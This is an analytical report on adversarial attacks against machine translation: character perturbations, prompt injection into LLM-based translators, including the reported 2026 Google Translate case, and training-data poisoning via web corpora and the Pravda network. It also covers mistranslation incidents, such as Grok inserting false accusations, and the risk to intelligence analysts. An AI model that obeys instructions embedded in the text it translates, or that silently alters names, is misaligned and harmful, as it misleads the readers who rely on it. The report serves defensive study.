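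To find damaging changes automatically, the researchers used a genetic algorithm, which generates many altered versions of a sentence, keeps the most harmful ones and combines them to make new ones. The algorithm doesn't need the system's parameters. One change was enough to reduce a vulnerable model's performance significantly, and three made most models practically useless. In tests of eight models on five tasks, including translation, attacks that aimed only to do damage brought performance close to zero. Every system they tested, including products from Google, Microsoft, Facebook and IBM, was vulnerable to at least three of the four kinds of change.

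Those results mostly concern spoiling an output, which is easier than forcing a specific one. Boucher and colleagues report that most of their targeted attacks also succeeded, but this covers tasks such as deciding whether a comment is toxic, where a system has very few possible answers. A translation system has tens of thousands of possible words at each step. The change from "paypal" to "father" shows how wrong a translation can be, but not that an attacker could have chosen "father".

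Current language models handle some of these characters better. In *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026), researchers put look-alike characters into exam questions and found that the most popular language models often recognised these and restored the originals. The researchers still found some that people read easily but the models did not recognise. The experiment didn't involve translation, so it gives only a rough idea of how a language model would treat an altered name in a document.

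Software can also clean the text before translating it, but it can't safely delete every invisible character. Persian routinely uses one of them in compound words and around prefixes and suffixes, according to *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* (2024), a study of Tibetan script. A Persian document may therefore contain many invisible characters without anyone having tampered with it.

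### Instructions inside the text

A translator built on a general language model receives the developer's instruction to translate and the user's document as one stretch of text. The model is trained to follow instructions, but it cannot always distinguish the developer's instructions from those in the document. If the document contains an instruction, the model may follow it instead of translating it. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

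Sun and Miceli-Barone (2024), in *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models*, tested whether an instruction in the source text could make a model answer a question instead of translating it. They used 817 English questions and their translations into German, French, Romanian and Russian, and put the instruction before each question. They tested six families of models, including GPT-3 and Llama 2, and counted a question as translated if the output ended with a question mark.

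They used this crude rule because BLEU could score a failed translation above a good one. For a question about films banned in Australia, a good translation scored 23, while an output that answered the question instead of translating it scored 39 because it shared more words with the reference.

Averaged over the models, the share of German questions that came out as English questions fell from 90.4 to 62.9 per cent when the request was present. For Russian it fell from 90.3 to 75.6 per cent. The researchers conclude that models are more easily distracted when the source text is in English. English questions did have lower scores, but their scores were already lower without the request. By a simple average over the four languages, the request lowered scores by about 21 percentage points in each direction. The two directions also involved different sets of models, so the comparison is imperfect.

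When translating from English into German and French, the biggest models in the GPT-3 family did much worse than the middle-sized ones. Two later models of the same size as the biggest GPT-3 did not show this decline. The researchers suggest that showing a model one example translation first can prevent it, as it did with Llama 2.

*A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation* (Miceli-Barone and Sun, 2024), by the same two researchers, tested the systems in the 2024 WMT competition. It reused the direct request and added more elaborate formats. In one, the input contains what looks like a finished translation, followed by a new task. Another wraps this in JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data. A language model, GPT-4o mini, judged whether each output was a translation, an answer or something else. The table shows the share judged to be answers.

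| Type of system | Question alone | Direct request | False translation, then new task | The same in JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General language models | 6% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Language models adapted for translation | 6% | 26% | 31% | 10% |
| Other competition entries | 6% | 22% | 30% | 13% |
| Online translation services | 7% | 14% | 32% | 6% |

The general models were clearly the easiest to divert with a direct request. The researchers describe the online services as strikingly robust. That was true against the direct request, but the services answered about as often as the adapted language models when given the false translation.

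The judge probably misclassified some outputs. It found answers in 6 or 7 per cent of cases even when the input contained only a question. It also classed 22 per cent of outputs from the other competition entries as answers to the direct request, although many of these systems used older translation designs that rarely, if ever, answer questions. The researchers didn't know how all of those entries worked, so some may have contained language models. The differences between the rows are more reliable than the exact percentages.

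The two studies also differ on the effect of English input. In translation from Czech to Ukrainian and from Japanese to Chinese, general models answered the direct request 23 percentage points less often when the whole input was in English than when it was in the expected source language. The online services, however, did worse with English in some of the elaborate formats. An attacker therefore couldn't assume that a request in English would work best on every system.

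In February 2026 a similar weakness turned up in Google Translate. The Decoder's *The new Gemini-based Google Translate can be hacked with simple words* reports that Google moved the service to its Gemini language models in December 2025, and that a Tumblr user later entered a question in Chinese with a request in English below it to answer the question. Google Translate answered the question instead of translating the request.

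*Prompt injection in google translate reveals base model*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, reports a 7 February repeat of the experiment. Google Translate gave Paris as the capital of France and 4 as the sum of 2 and 2. The method worked about half the time with a question about whether it was conscious. The post doesn't give the number of attempts, so that figure is only a rough impression.

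By 10 February some readers of the post had failed to reproduce the result, including one on a phone, while another still got answers in a desktop browser. Google may have been giving different users different translation models. Android Central's *Google Translate's latest upgrade surprised everyone by turning into a chatbot* links the behaviour to the service's "Advanced" mode, which uses Gemini. According to the LessWrong post, Google doesn't pay rewards for reports of prompt injection in its AI products.

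The case shows that a widely used translator sometimes obeyed the text it was supposed to translate, but not that an attacker could use this to falsify a name. An answer to a question is conspicuous in a translation. To change a name unnoticed, an attacker would need the model to alter one word, translate everything else faithfully and leave no sign of the request, which none of these experiments tested.

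### Which attacks could change a name, and what removes them

The attacks differ in how well they control a single name, how easily a reader of the source language would notice them, and how likely they are to survive when a person retypes the document, a scanner reads a printout or speech recognition transcribes a recording. Most of the last column below is inference, because none of the translation experiments included these steps.

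| Attack | Control over one name | What a reader of the source sees | Retyping, scanning or speech recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited letters | Can remove or garble it, but rarely choose the replacement | Misspellings | A typist or speech recognition would probably correct them; a scan might keep them |
| Replaced words | Forced common words into most test sentences, but no tests of names | Real words, some of them out of place | Probably survives all three |
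| Invisible or look-alike characters | Can spoil it, but choosing the replacement is harder | Usually nothing | All three normally remove them |
| Instructions | Potentially the finest, but untested | A sentence that doesn't belong | The words survive, but the layout may not |

An instruction could, in principle, give an attacker the finest control, because it can mention any name directly. An attacker who searches for odd letters or words can only exploit whatever the system happens to confuse. But the instruction appears in the document in plain words. If it is in English, an analyst who looks at the original could understand it even if they can't read the rest.

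Even an expert in the language won't notice invisible or look-alike characters on the screen, but these characters exist only in the digital file. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026), a study of spam filters, tested whether they survive an ordinary text message. Both kinds arrived intact and looked the same on Android phones and iPhones. The control character that reverses text did not survive, because the messaging program corrupted it while the sender was composing the message. An analyst who pastes text from an intercepted message into a translator could therefore paste some of these characters too.

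Printing and scanning a document would normally remove them, since scanning software identifies characters by their shapes and assigns new codes. *Invisible Threats* (2023) explores an exception in which an attacker has tampered with the scanning software so that certain marks in an image make it add invisible characters to the text. The attacker would need access to the office's software as well as control of the document.

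Retyping and scanning also destroy the evidence, because a printout doesn't show whether the original file contained a hidden character.

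## What corpus studies and reported incidents show

In the training experiments, the researchers added the poisoned text to the training data themselves. A real attacker's text would first have to be collected by a web crawler, then pass through the mining software and the developer's filters. Corpus studies suggest that it sometimes could. Several public translation services have mistranslated politically sensitive names, but there is no proof that anyone planted the errors in the training data in any of the incidents below.

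### Getting a false pair through the mining software

Xu and colleagues tested part of this route with Bitextor, the mining software behind the ParaCrawl corpus.

The researchers copied 48 pairs of German and English news pages from the website of the UN refugee agency. They made 144 poison instances with "stop refugees" in place of "help refugees", divided equally into short, medium and long sentences. They tested one length at a time, adding one poison instance to each pair of pages. The last filter, Bicleaner, gives each sentence pair a confidence score, and the researchers set a strict minimum of 0.7. They then ran the same pages with correct translations in place of the poison.

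| Length of the English sentence | Poison instances that passed | Clean instances that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 3–10 words | 40.3% | 47.9% |
| 20–30 words | 47.9% | 55.5% |
| 50–97 words | 17.3% | 23.6% |
| Average | 35.2% | 42.3% |

Bitextor also dropped more than half of the correct translations, so most of the poisoned translations it stopped would probably have failed even with the right wording. The false wording lowered the pass rate by only about 7 percentage points, making a poisoned translation about 17 per cent less likely to pass than a correct one. This small difference is to be expected, because Bitextor checks whether two sentences match overall and only one word is false.

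At the average rate, an attacker would need to plant about 90 pairs to get 32 into the corpus, which was usually enough for the attack to work on a phrase with no clean instances. The attacker would need to plant about 5,800 to get 2,048 into the corpus, enough for the attack to work about half the time on a common word. Both figures assume that the crawler collects every page.

The main objection to the test is that it assumes a crawler would collect the attacker's page. The researchers started from pages they already had, so they tested only the filter. They answer in a footnote that Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages that many developers use, often archives blogs and other self-published sites, so an attacker could publish a page and wait for it to be archived.

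The answer shows that pages can enter the archive by this route, but not how likely any particular page is to be included. Baack (2024), in *Common Crawl's Impact on Generative AI*, quotes the archive's main crawl engineer, who calls the share of the web it holds "very, very small". Getting a page into ParaCrawl itself is harder than the footnote implies, because its builders mined selected websites and did not draw on Common Crawl. A new blog might also do worse than the refugee agency's pages, which are probably closer translations of each other than most web pages are.

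### Errors already in web corpora

*Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021), the best-known audit of mined corpora, gives some idea of what gets past the filters without any attacker. Its 51 volunteers read samples of up to 100 sentences or sentence pairs from each of 205 language-specific collections. Three of the five datasets in the audit were parallel corpora.

| Corpus | Correct pairs, all languages counted equally | Correct pairs, weighted by size | Wrong translations, all languages counted equally | Languages with under half correct |
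|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCAligned | 29.3% | 53.5% | 29.5% | 44 of 65 |
| ParaCrawl 7.1 | 76.1% | 83.0% | 19.2% | 4 of 21 |
| WikiMatrix | 23.7% | 50.6% | 68.2% | 19 of 20 |

The remaining pairs were in the wrong language or contained no real language, such as strings of product codes. The first column of percentages is much lower than the second for CCAligned and WikiMatrix because the smallest languages had the worst data. The volunteers found no correct pairs in seven of the CCAligned languages.

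These are rough estimates. Only one person rated each sentence, some raters did not speak the language, and the researchers deliberately included the smallest collections. But they also told raters to forgive mistakes that preserved the overall meaning, so a strict translator would have found more errors. The figures describe corpora from 2021 and earlier, and developers today may be using cleaner ones.

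In the average CCAligned language, 5.3 per cent of the sampled pairs were pornographic. Presumably no developer wanted that text in a translation corpus, and nobody wrote it to influence a translation system. It is more direct evidence than the Bitextor test that unwanted text from outsiders reaches parallel corpora, because it came from a real crawl.

The audit supports Wang and colleagues' view that planted sentences wouldn't stand out in the data for a small language. The high error rates don't mean that these corpora contain attacks, or even that the errors would cause a consistent mistranslation. If a name has ten different wrong translations, a model is unlikely to settle on any one of them, whereas an attacker's sentences would all repeat the same one.

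### Changing a dataset after its makers have chosen the pages

An attacker may not need to wait for a crawler to collect planted text. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied two ways of changing data that a dataset's makers had already chosen to include.

The first concerns datasets that consist of web addresses, including several large collections of captioned images. Each developer downloads the images separately, so if a website's registration lapses, someone else can buy the address and supply different images to everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards. The researchers estimated that controlling 0.01 per cent of the images in LAION-400M, or about 40,000, would have cost no more than $60. They bought some lapsed addresses themselves and counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, but they returned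 only error messages.

The second concerns Wikipedia, which regularly publishes a copy of all its articles. If someone makes a malicious edit just before an article is copied, the false text stays in that copy even if an editor removes it from the site an hour later. The researchers estimated that an attacker could get false text into 6.5 per cent of English articles this way. For the other languages they examined, the estimates ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 per cent, and 22 of those Wikipedias were easier to poison than the English one. They did not test this with real edits, and they expect bans and limits on editing would keep a real attacker well below these rates.

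The Wikipedia result is more relevant to translation, because WikiMatrix comes from Wikipedia and developers working on small languages often depend on Wikipedia for much of their text. But to plant a false sentence pair, an attacker would need matching sentences in two language editions, and the mining software would have to pair them. The study didn't test that. The risk from lapsed addresses is lower for text mined from Common Crawl, because the archive distributes the text itself rather than links to it.

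The makers of six of the image datasets have since added cryptographic hashes, short codes that reveal any change to a file. The revised paper lists three large datasets that came out after its first version, and none of them has hashes. One reason may be that developers who check hashes lose data. Of 3.3 million images in one older collection, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. A developer who kept only the matching images would have thrown away 1.8 million others, most of them presumably harmless.

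Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that somebody had already used the first method. They searched for websites whose owners and images had both changed. In one dataset they found a single case, where a domain trader had replaced every image with an advertisement. In LAION-400M they checked a few thousand sites and found nothing that looked malicious. They knew of no real attack on a dataset of this kind. Their search is stronger evidence than an absence of news reports, but it covered only images in two datasets.

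### The Pravda network

Since then, investigators have reported that the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, may be trying to influence AI systems by publishing huge numbers of articles. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, the network has about 150 sites, which published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. Most of the material comes from Russian state media, officials and sympathetic influencers.

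The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, calls the tactic "LLM grooming" and describes it in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*. The project thinks the network's main aim was probably to manipulate AI. Investigators infer this from how the sites behave, and the network might simply want to fill search results or make it look as if many outlets had confirmed a claim.

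Much of the reporting confuses two ways such a site can affect a chatbot. A chatbot that searches the web while answering can find a Pravda page and repeat it. This doesn't change the model, and the company can stop it by blocking the site. If the page is in the training data, it may change the model's parameters, and blocking the site afterwards doesn't undo that.

The most quoted figure comes from NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. In March 2025 it reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's claims in 33 per cent of their answers to questions on those subjects. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) mentions training data in its headline, but the NewsGuard passage it quotes refers to "retrieved data", which suggests the chatbots found the claims through search. The Alliance's summary also links the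 33 per cent directly to training data. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) describes citations in Wikipedia articles, notes on X and chatbot conversations. None of this shows that a model learned anything from the network in training.

*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), a later study of training data by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), reports that Common Crawl held 37 pages from the network's English site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Each monthly release has roughly 2 billion items, so even if all 40,000 pages were in a single release, they would make up about 0.002 per cent of it. But the number of pages matters more than their share of the release when few other sites cover the subject.

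The figures are also relevant to Xu and colleagues' idea that an attacker could publish poisoned text and wait for it to be collected. DFRLab dates the English site to 2023, so the archive collected almost nothing from it for a year or more, and then a great deal. An attacker with an ordinary blog could wait just as long, and the archive might never collect much from it.

DFRLab tested whether a model had memorized text of this kind by giving Llama 3.1 405B, an openly available model from Meta, the first sentence of an article and checking whether it wrote the rest. DFRLab couldn't test most of the Pravda material because the model's training data ends in December 2023, but it did test an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023, and the model reproduced it almost word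 for word.

Common Crawl had collected nearly 10,000 pages from Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to another Russian operation, but DFRLab couldn't get the model to reproduce any of them. DFRLab takes this as a sign that pages in the archive don't always end up in the training data. That may be right, but models don't memorise everything they learn from, so some of the pages may still have been used. Most of the archived pages from websites linked to Glassbridge, a Chinese operation, were empty because the crawler doesn't run the code that fills in their text.

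DFRLab concludes that somebody has already compromised LLM training data. The RT result supports this to the extent that a widely used model memorised a piece of propaganda. It doesn't show that text from the Pravda network changed any model, and DFRLab acknowledges that it couldn't yet test this properly.

The findings are even weaker evidence about translation. The network spreads claims about events, and a model that repeats a false claim about Ukraine may still translate every Ukrainian name correctly. The network would have to pair a name consistently with the wrong equivalent in another language to cause a mistranslation, and DFRLab didn't look for such pairs. Its audit does show that an organised publisher can get tens of thousands of pages into a public archive within a year, far more than the sentence pairs used in any of the successful translation experiments.

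### Incidents before 2025

In one of the earliest public cases, shortly before the 2008 US election, users of Microsoft's English-to-German service noticed that it replaced the name of one party's candidate with the name of somebody from the other party. Microsoft's *Politically Incorrect Machines* (2008) attributes the error to the software that pairs up sentences for training, which sometimes matches a sentence with one that isn't its translation. Because a name may occur only a few times among millions of sentences, a few bad matches can link it to the wrong name.

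The explanation came from Microsoft alone, and its post doesn't show the sentences responsible. It is plausible because Kreutzer and colleagues later found many incorrect sentence pairs in mined corpora. The system was an older statistical design, but neural systems also learn rare names from a few examples. If Microsoft was right, an accident can produce a fluent sentence containing a rival's name that an analyst might well mistake for an attack.

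In January 2016, Google Translate began translating the Ukrainian for "Russian Federation" into the Russian for "Mordor", the evil realm in Tolkien's novels. It also translated the surname of Sergei Lavrov, Russia's foreign minister, as "sad little horse". RFE/RL's *Google Translate Makes Russia 'Mordor,' Lavrov 'Sad Little Horse'* reported at the time that it was unclear whether this was a hack or a malfunction. Ukrainian media had also reported that "Russians" was translated as "occupiers", but RFE/RL couldn't reproduce that result.

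Google's press office attributed the errors to how the service works, explaining that it looks for patterns in hundreds of millions of documents, according to Meduza's *Spokesperson explains why Google Translate thought Russia is Tolkien's land of evil* (2016). Lorenzetti's *Google Translate Mistakes Russia for J.R.R. Tolkein's 'Mordor'* (2016) reports Google's statement that the bug had entered the service automatically.

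Even if the errors arose "automatically", someone could have caused them on purpose, because a system that learns from documents without human involvement will also learn from documents that somebody planted. Scroll.in mentions two facts that could explain the errors. Some Ukrainians did use these terms after Russia took Crimea, so the system could have picked them up from sincere or joking text. Users could also suggest translations by hand, so a group of them could have pushed the terms deliberately. RFE/RL lists earlier political errors in the same language pair, and they didn't all favour one side. In late 2015, for example, the service translated "All-Ukrainian" as "All-Russian". This mix fits a system learning from the language people used during the conflict at least as well as it fits a single campaign.

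In August 2016, users found that Bing translated "Daesh", an Arabic name for the Islamic State, as "Saudi Arabia". Of the reported cases, this one has the strongest hint of intent. Mamdouh Najjar, a Microsoft vice president in Saudi Arabia, apologised for what he called an unintentional error. He suggested that crowdsourcing could have caused it, since Bing might adopt a translation if more than about 1,000 people proposed it (IBTimes UK, *Microsoft slammed for Bing's translation of Isis acronym 'Daesh' to 'Saudi Arabia'*, 2016). Microsoft fixed the error within hours of spotting it (Business Insider, *Microsoft's Bing got in trouble…*).

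Digital Journal describes the cause as uncertain and Najjar's account as speculation. If he was right, a crowd of users probably caused the mistranslation deliberately through a feedback form and didn't need to plant training data. That method takes a thousand people, or at least a thousand accounts, and a company can block it by changing one rule. The two terms also appear together in a great deal of news, so badly matched sentences in the training data could have linked them, as in 2008. Nobody outside Microsoft can tell whether Najjar was right without Bing's record of the suggestions.

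Facebook gave a more detailed explanation in January 2020, after its Burmese-to-English translation turned Xi Jinping's name into "Mr Shithole" during his state visit to Myanmar. The phrase appeared repeatedly in a translated post from the official page of Aung San Suu Kyi, the country's leader. The Wire's *Facebook says technical error caused vulgar translation of Chinese leader's name* (2020) reports the company's apology. Language Log's *President Shithole* quotes a press report that Xi's name was missing from the system's Burmese database, so the system returned a guess, and that other Burmese words beginning with similar sounds produced the same obscenity.

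That last detail makes an attack unlikely. Someone who wanted to insult Xi would have had no reason to target unrelated words that happen to sound like his name, whereas a system guessing from fragments of an unknown word would behave this way. The test comes from Facebook, but anyone with access to the service could have repeated it for a short time. Facebook then switched off Burmese-to-English translation, according to Global Voices' *Facebook apologizes for translating Chinese leader Xi Jinping's name as Mr Shithole* (2020).

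### Incidents in 2025 and 2026

In February 2025 the Japanese broadcaster NHK shut down its automatic subtitles in nine languages because the Chinese ones had called the Senkaku Islands the "Diaoyu Islands". The name mattered because a Japanese broadcaster was using it for islands that Japan controls and China claims. NHK attributed the wording to Google's AI translation, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Jiji Press' *NHK ends AI-based multilingual subtitle service due to Senkaku Islands being shown* (2025) notes that Diaoyu is the Chinese name. A system trained on ordinary Chinese text would be expected to use it, so the wording can be explained without an attacker and is hardly even a mistranslation.

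In July 2025, Siddaramaiah, chief minister of the Indian state of Karnataka, posted a message in Kannada mourning an actress, and Meta translated it into English as saying that he had "passed away". Capital Business' *Meta apologises after auto-translated post declares India minister 'dead'* (2025) quotes a Meta spokesperson who said the company had fixed the issue. The Week's *Meta apologises for inaccurate Kannada translation claims to have fixed issue* (2025) gives only a broad explanation, attributing the mistranslation to an error by the company's translation model. A day after Meta's statement, CNN (2025) found that the Instagram version now described the dead actress as paying "his last respects". Both errors seem to come from mixing up who did what in the sentence, and a planted error about one man would probably not have produced the second one.

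Several recent cases involve Grok, the AI model that X uses to translate posts. In January 2026, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, thanked the president of the Maldives in Dhivehi for his Republic Day greetings. Grok's English translation added an accusation that the Maldivian government had taken part in "anti-India campaigns" (NDTV, *Grok AI Mistranslates PM's Maldives Post, Inserts "Anti-India Campaigns"*). X corrected the translation soon afterwards, according to Deccan Herald's *Grok AI Mistranslates PM Modi Reply to Maldives President* (2026).

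Neither report includes an explanation from the company. The translation looks like text made up by a model that handles Dhivehi poorly, although the false claim would have suited anyone hoping to damage relations between the two countries. Almost everything else in the translation was wrong too. It confused Republic Day with Independence Day and seems to have treated the Dhivehi for "thank you" as the name of a government.

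The causes of some errors are obvious from the words themselves. The Free Press Journal's *Flydubai Flight FZ1073 Stabbing* reports that Grok turned the name of an Indian pilot, Captain Smit Machchhar, into "Captain Mosquito Smith". His surname resembles the Hindi word for mosquito. Grok gave the same explanation when a user complained, but the spelling is better evidence, because a chatbot's account of its own mistake is a guess.

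The most useful recent evidence comes from tests by Spanish fact-checkers at Maldita.es, reported in *¿En España, en Italia o en Francia?* (2026). One Spanish post on X, with two million views, shared a video that supposedly showed a clash with police. The post began with a Spanish flag and the words "En España" (in Spain). X's translation placed the video in France when the fact-checkers set their account to French, and in Italy when they set it to Italian. In another post, the translation changed "una mujer española" (a Spanish woman) to an Italian woman. Sometimes it changed only the flag.

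This comes close to the error an intelligence office would fear most, because the sentence is fluent and mostly correct, but one country has silently replaced another. However, the replacement depended on the reader's language settings, which suggests that the system was adapting the text to its audience, as some translators do when they replace a foreign reference with a local one. An attacker trying to spread a claim about France would have little reason to tell Italians the same thing about Italy.

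Maldita.es also describes a Persian post in which, according to users' screenshots, Grok changed "operatives of the evil Mohammad" to "evil Zionist and Jewish operatives". That looks less like a clumsy adaptation, but the evidence consists of screenshots, which can't show where the wording came from.

MobileSyrup's *The government's AI translation tool keeps making mistakes* (2026) reports that GCTranslate, the Canadian government's own translation tool, made many errors in its first six months.

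### What the public record can show about covert cases

In these incidents, the explanation almost always came from the company that ran the service. The company has the training data and the logs, so it is best placed to know the cause, but it also has good reasons to prefer "technical error" to "somebody manipulated our system". None of the explanations included the training sentences or user suggestions an outsider would need to check them. The Facebook and Maldita.es cases are easier to judge because the pattern of errors is evidence about the cause.

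The incidents also became public because they were easy to notice. They involved presidents, ministers, a country's name or an obscenity, usually on services with millions of users, many of whom could read the original. An attack that made a translation system confuse two minor officials or two villages would not attract such attention. If only analysts who didn't know the source language read the translations, they might never notice the error.

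A made-up calculation shows how little the silence proves. Suppose that attackers have planted 20 mistranslations and that each has a probability d of becoming public as a deliberate act. If the cases are independent, the chance that the public knows of none of them is

(1 − d)²⁰

For conspicuous errors, d might be 0.5, and the chance of no confirmed cases would be about one in a million. For obscure names, d might be 0.05, and the chance would be 36 per cent. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore decent evidence against a large number of conspicuous attacks but very weak evidence against inconspicuous ones, and it is not evidence that inconspicuous ones exist.

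In early 2026, users deliberately and openly manipulated a deployed translator, getting Google Translate to answer questions. Proof of covert data poisoning might come from an insider or from a government that caught the attacker. An intelligence service that found such a case would probably keep it secret, so even a confirmed attack might not become public.

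## What an adversary could gain against intelligence users

Nobody has publicly documented an adversary using targeted mistranslation against an intelligence service. Any estimate of the possible gain is an inference from the training experiments, a few public documents about how analysts use machine translation, and statements by officials and outside experts, most of whom write about poisoned data in general.

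On that evidence, the most plausible gain is hiding documents about an obscure person from analysts who search in English. Getting a false statement into a finished intelligence report looks harder, at least where a linguist checks the translation first.

### Which systems these offices use

Much of the information about what an adversary could gain is secret, including the DoD Office of Inspector General's classified *Evaluation of DoD Intelligence Agencies' Use of Human Language Technology* (2023). Nearly all the public documents are American, and several come from companies with products to sell.

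Commercial translation products are the best documented. On 4 February 2026 Intelligence Community News reported that the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office had given a contract to LILT, a Californian translation company. DefenseScoop's *CDAO invests in AI-enabled translation for military-wide use* quotes a press release that lists uses from understanding foreign technical documents to supporting "direct action missions", the military term for raids and similar strikes. Briefly's *OpenAI's Open-Weight Models Are Coming to the US Military* adds that LILT analyses foreign intelligence for the military on government servers with no internet connection. Two sellers make broader claims. Carahsoft's *LILT Solutions for the Public Sector* describes LILT as deployed across US defence and intelligence, with an emphasis on languages that have little data, and RWS's *Government Solutions* lists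 the intelligence community as a past customer.

Cutting a server off from the internet keeps secret documents from leaking out, but it doesn't change what the model learned before it was installed. LILT has used both its own models and open ones such as Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, so the buyer of a commercial product may get a model trained on text that a third company chose.

Some offices may run openly released translation models themselves. In *Improving MT-enabled Triage Performance with Multiple MT Outputs*, Martindale and Carpuat (2025) studied analysts at a US intelligence agency. They chose Meta's NLLB-200 as their main system, partly because an office can run it on an internal network with little expertise. They say it would be a logical choice, but don't say that the agency uses it every day. Their second system was SYSTRAN, a commercial product that the US Air Force has long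 worked with.

Agencies also train their own translation systems. *Successful Tech Transfer of MT Research in Government* (Baker, 2020) describes a Defense Department system trained first on 50 million general sentence pairs, including news, parliamentary proceedings, film subtitles and Wikipedia headlines, and then on 30,000 pairs from the specialist field the agency needed, such as patents. Six languages were in trial use at the time. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, ran the *MATERIAL* programme from 2017 to let analysts use English to search foreign-language text and speech, even if they didn't know the language. The programme's products include translation systems for Pashto, Somali, Farsi and six other languages, as well as web crawlers for government use (IARPA, 2022).

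General language models are the newest addition. ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, describes GenAI.mil as the platform through which the Pentagon is adopting commercial models. The article doesn't mention translation, but a platform meant for about three million people will presumably be used for it. Some officials use a public website instead. Abigail Haddad, a former AI engineer at the Department of Homeland Security, wrote in FedScoop that government documents either go untranslated or end up in Google Translate. She was writing about civilian agencies as well as her own, not about intelligence offices in particular.

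| System | Who chose the training text | What the office itself controls |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial product | The vendor, or the developer of an open model underneath | The contract, and any examples it adds |
| Openly released model | The model's developer | Whether to use it, and any fine-tuning data |
| In-house system | The office, mostly from collections that outsiders wrote | The choice of collections, and the small specialist set |
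| General language model | The model's developer, partly from public text | The instructions, and sometimes fine-tuning data |
| Rule-based system | Nobody, because it has no training text | The dictionary |

The last row refers to Motrans, an older government system that looks words up in dictionaries that specialists maintain. Analysts across the US intelligence community can still use it, according to Martindale and Carpuat. Its translations read badly, but planted sentence pairs can't affect them unless a person copies the wrong name into a dictionary.

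Baker lists control of the training data as one advantage of building a system with open-source software, but that control is limited. At ten seconds per pair, one person at the agency could read the 30,000 specialist pairs in about 80 hours, while the 50 million general pairs would take more than 70 working years.

### What a wrong name does to the work

Martindale and Carpuat describe scanning, the work most exposed to such an error. An office collects far more foreign-language text than its linguists can read, so analysts who know the subject but not the language go through machine translations and label each document relevant or "nothing to report". The relevant ones go to a human translator before anyone uses them in a report.

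An adversary who wants to hide someone needs only a mistranslation that makes an important document look dull, because probably nobody will look at the document again. If a mistranslation instead makes a dull document look important, a linguist reads it and the error wastes some time. The rule that protects intelligence reports from false statements therefore does not protect them from omissions.

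Names matter a great deal at this stage. In the study, 26 analysts judged Persian comments on news articles, looking for opinions about the war in Ukraine or about Hezbollah and the Islamic State. Those given a single neural translation correctly identified which party a comment concerned nearly 80 per cent of the time, but correctly judged whether the opinion was favourable only 70.5 per cent of the time. Martindale and Carpuat attribute the higher figure to analysts being able to spot the name. An error planted in a name would remove the clue that analysts use best.

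The analysts were also fairly good at knowing when to doubt themselves, since their confidence rose and fell with their accuracy. That is reassuring about ordinary errors but may not apply to planted ones, because a reader who doesn't know the source language has to look for clumsy or implausible wording, and a fluent sentence with one wrong name has neither. The study can't settle this, because nobody had tampered with the translations and the researchers had picked the 61 comments so that some of the translations would mislead.

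A wrong name can also merge two people. Suppose a system translates an arms broker's name as the name of a real customs official. The broker's meetings then go into the official's file, and an analyst may start to suspect the wrong man. If the system makes the error only some of the time, it splits the broker's records between two names, and each set makes him look less active and less well connected than he is. Chen and colleagues' surname test gives only indirect support for the merging case, because it used an insult rather than another person's name.

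Ordinary errors already cause some of these effects without an attack. Baker shows that the agency's older system turned Professor Hawking into "Professor Hodgen", so an analyst who searched for Hawking would have missed that sentence.

A mistranslation that changes a statement's meaning, such as "stop refugees" in place of "help refugees", would do the most damage where people read translations closely but quickly, for example when they follow a foreign government's public statements. The GDELT Project's *AI's Pivot To Fluency & Existential Non-Determinism* notes that diplomats choose words carefully and that small differences in wording show what a government considers sensitive. It also describes new translation tools changing a word from "grain" to "gas" to "weapons" between runs. If such changes are common, an attacker's single altered phrase would be hard to pick out and would add little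 to the confusion. However, the attacker's error would be the same in every run, so it might look more trustworthy than a random one.

People under pressure may skip the required human check before reporting. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) relays a CNN account, based on four anonymous sources, that US forces prepared to intercept a Chinese vessel because an intelligence report said it was carrying parts for nuclear weapons. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China with false intel* reports that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo, the analyst used AI again to write up the finding, and military aircraft were in the air before the operation stopped. This was an accident, and no account of it mentions translation, but it is the best public evidence that a machine's mistake about one noun can get past the people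 who should catch it.

The remaining harm is loss of trust, which doesn't depend on any particular document. An office that found one planted name would have no quick way to learn how many others there were. Trust was already limited in Martindale and Carpuat's study, where fewer than half of the analysts felt safe relying on the machine translation they had at work. More distrust might help if it led people to check the originals, but it would do harm if they stopped using translations from languages in which the office has no linguists, because they would then be unable to read those documents at all.

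### Readers who can and cannot see the original

A linguist with the original on the same screen will notice a wrong name as soon as she looks at that sentence, while someone reading only the English has just the context to go on. An analyst who can't read Persian but has the source text can compare the shape of a name with one a linguist has written down for her, or paste the name into a search box.

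All of this helps only with documents that someone has already found. If a search misses a document, even an expert linguist never sees it. Searching the source text protects against this.

A made-up example shows how much difference this makes. An office holds 400 documents that name a certain person. The system mistranslates the name half the time, and the analysts search only the English translations for the correct spelling. Assume that each document mentions the name once, that one error doesn't make another more likely, and that the analysts don't think of searching for the wrong name. Let N be the number of documents, p the probability that the translation hides the name, and s the share of documents that a search of the source text would find. The expected number of missed documents is

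N × p × (1 − s)

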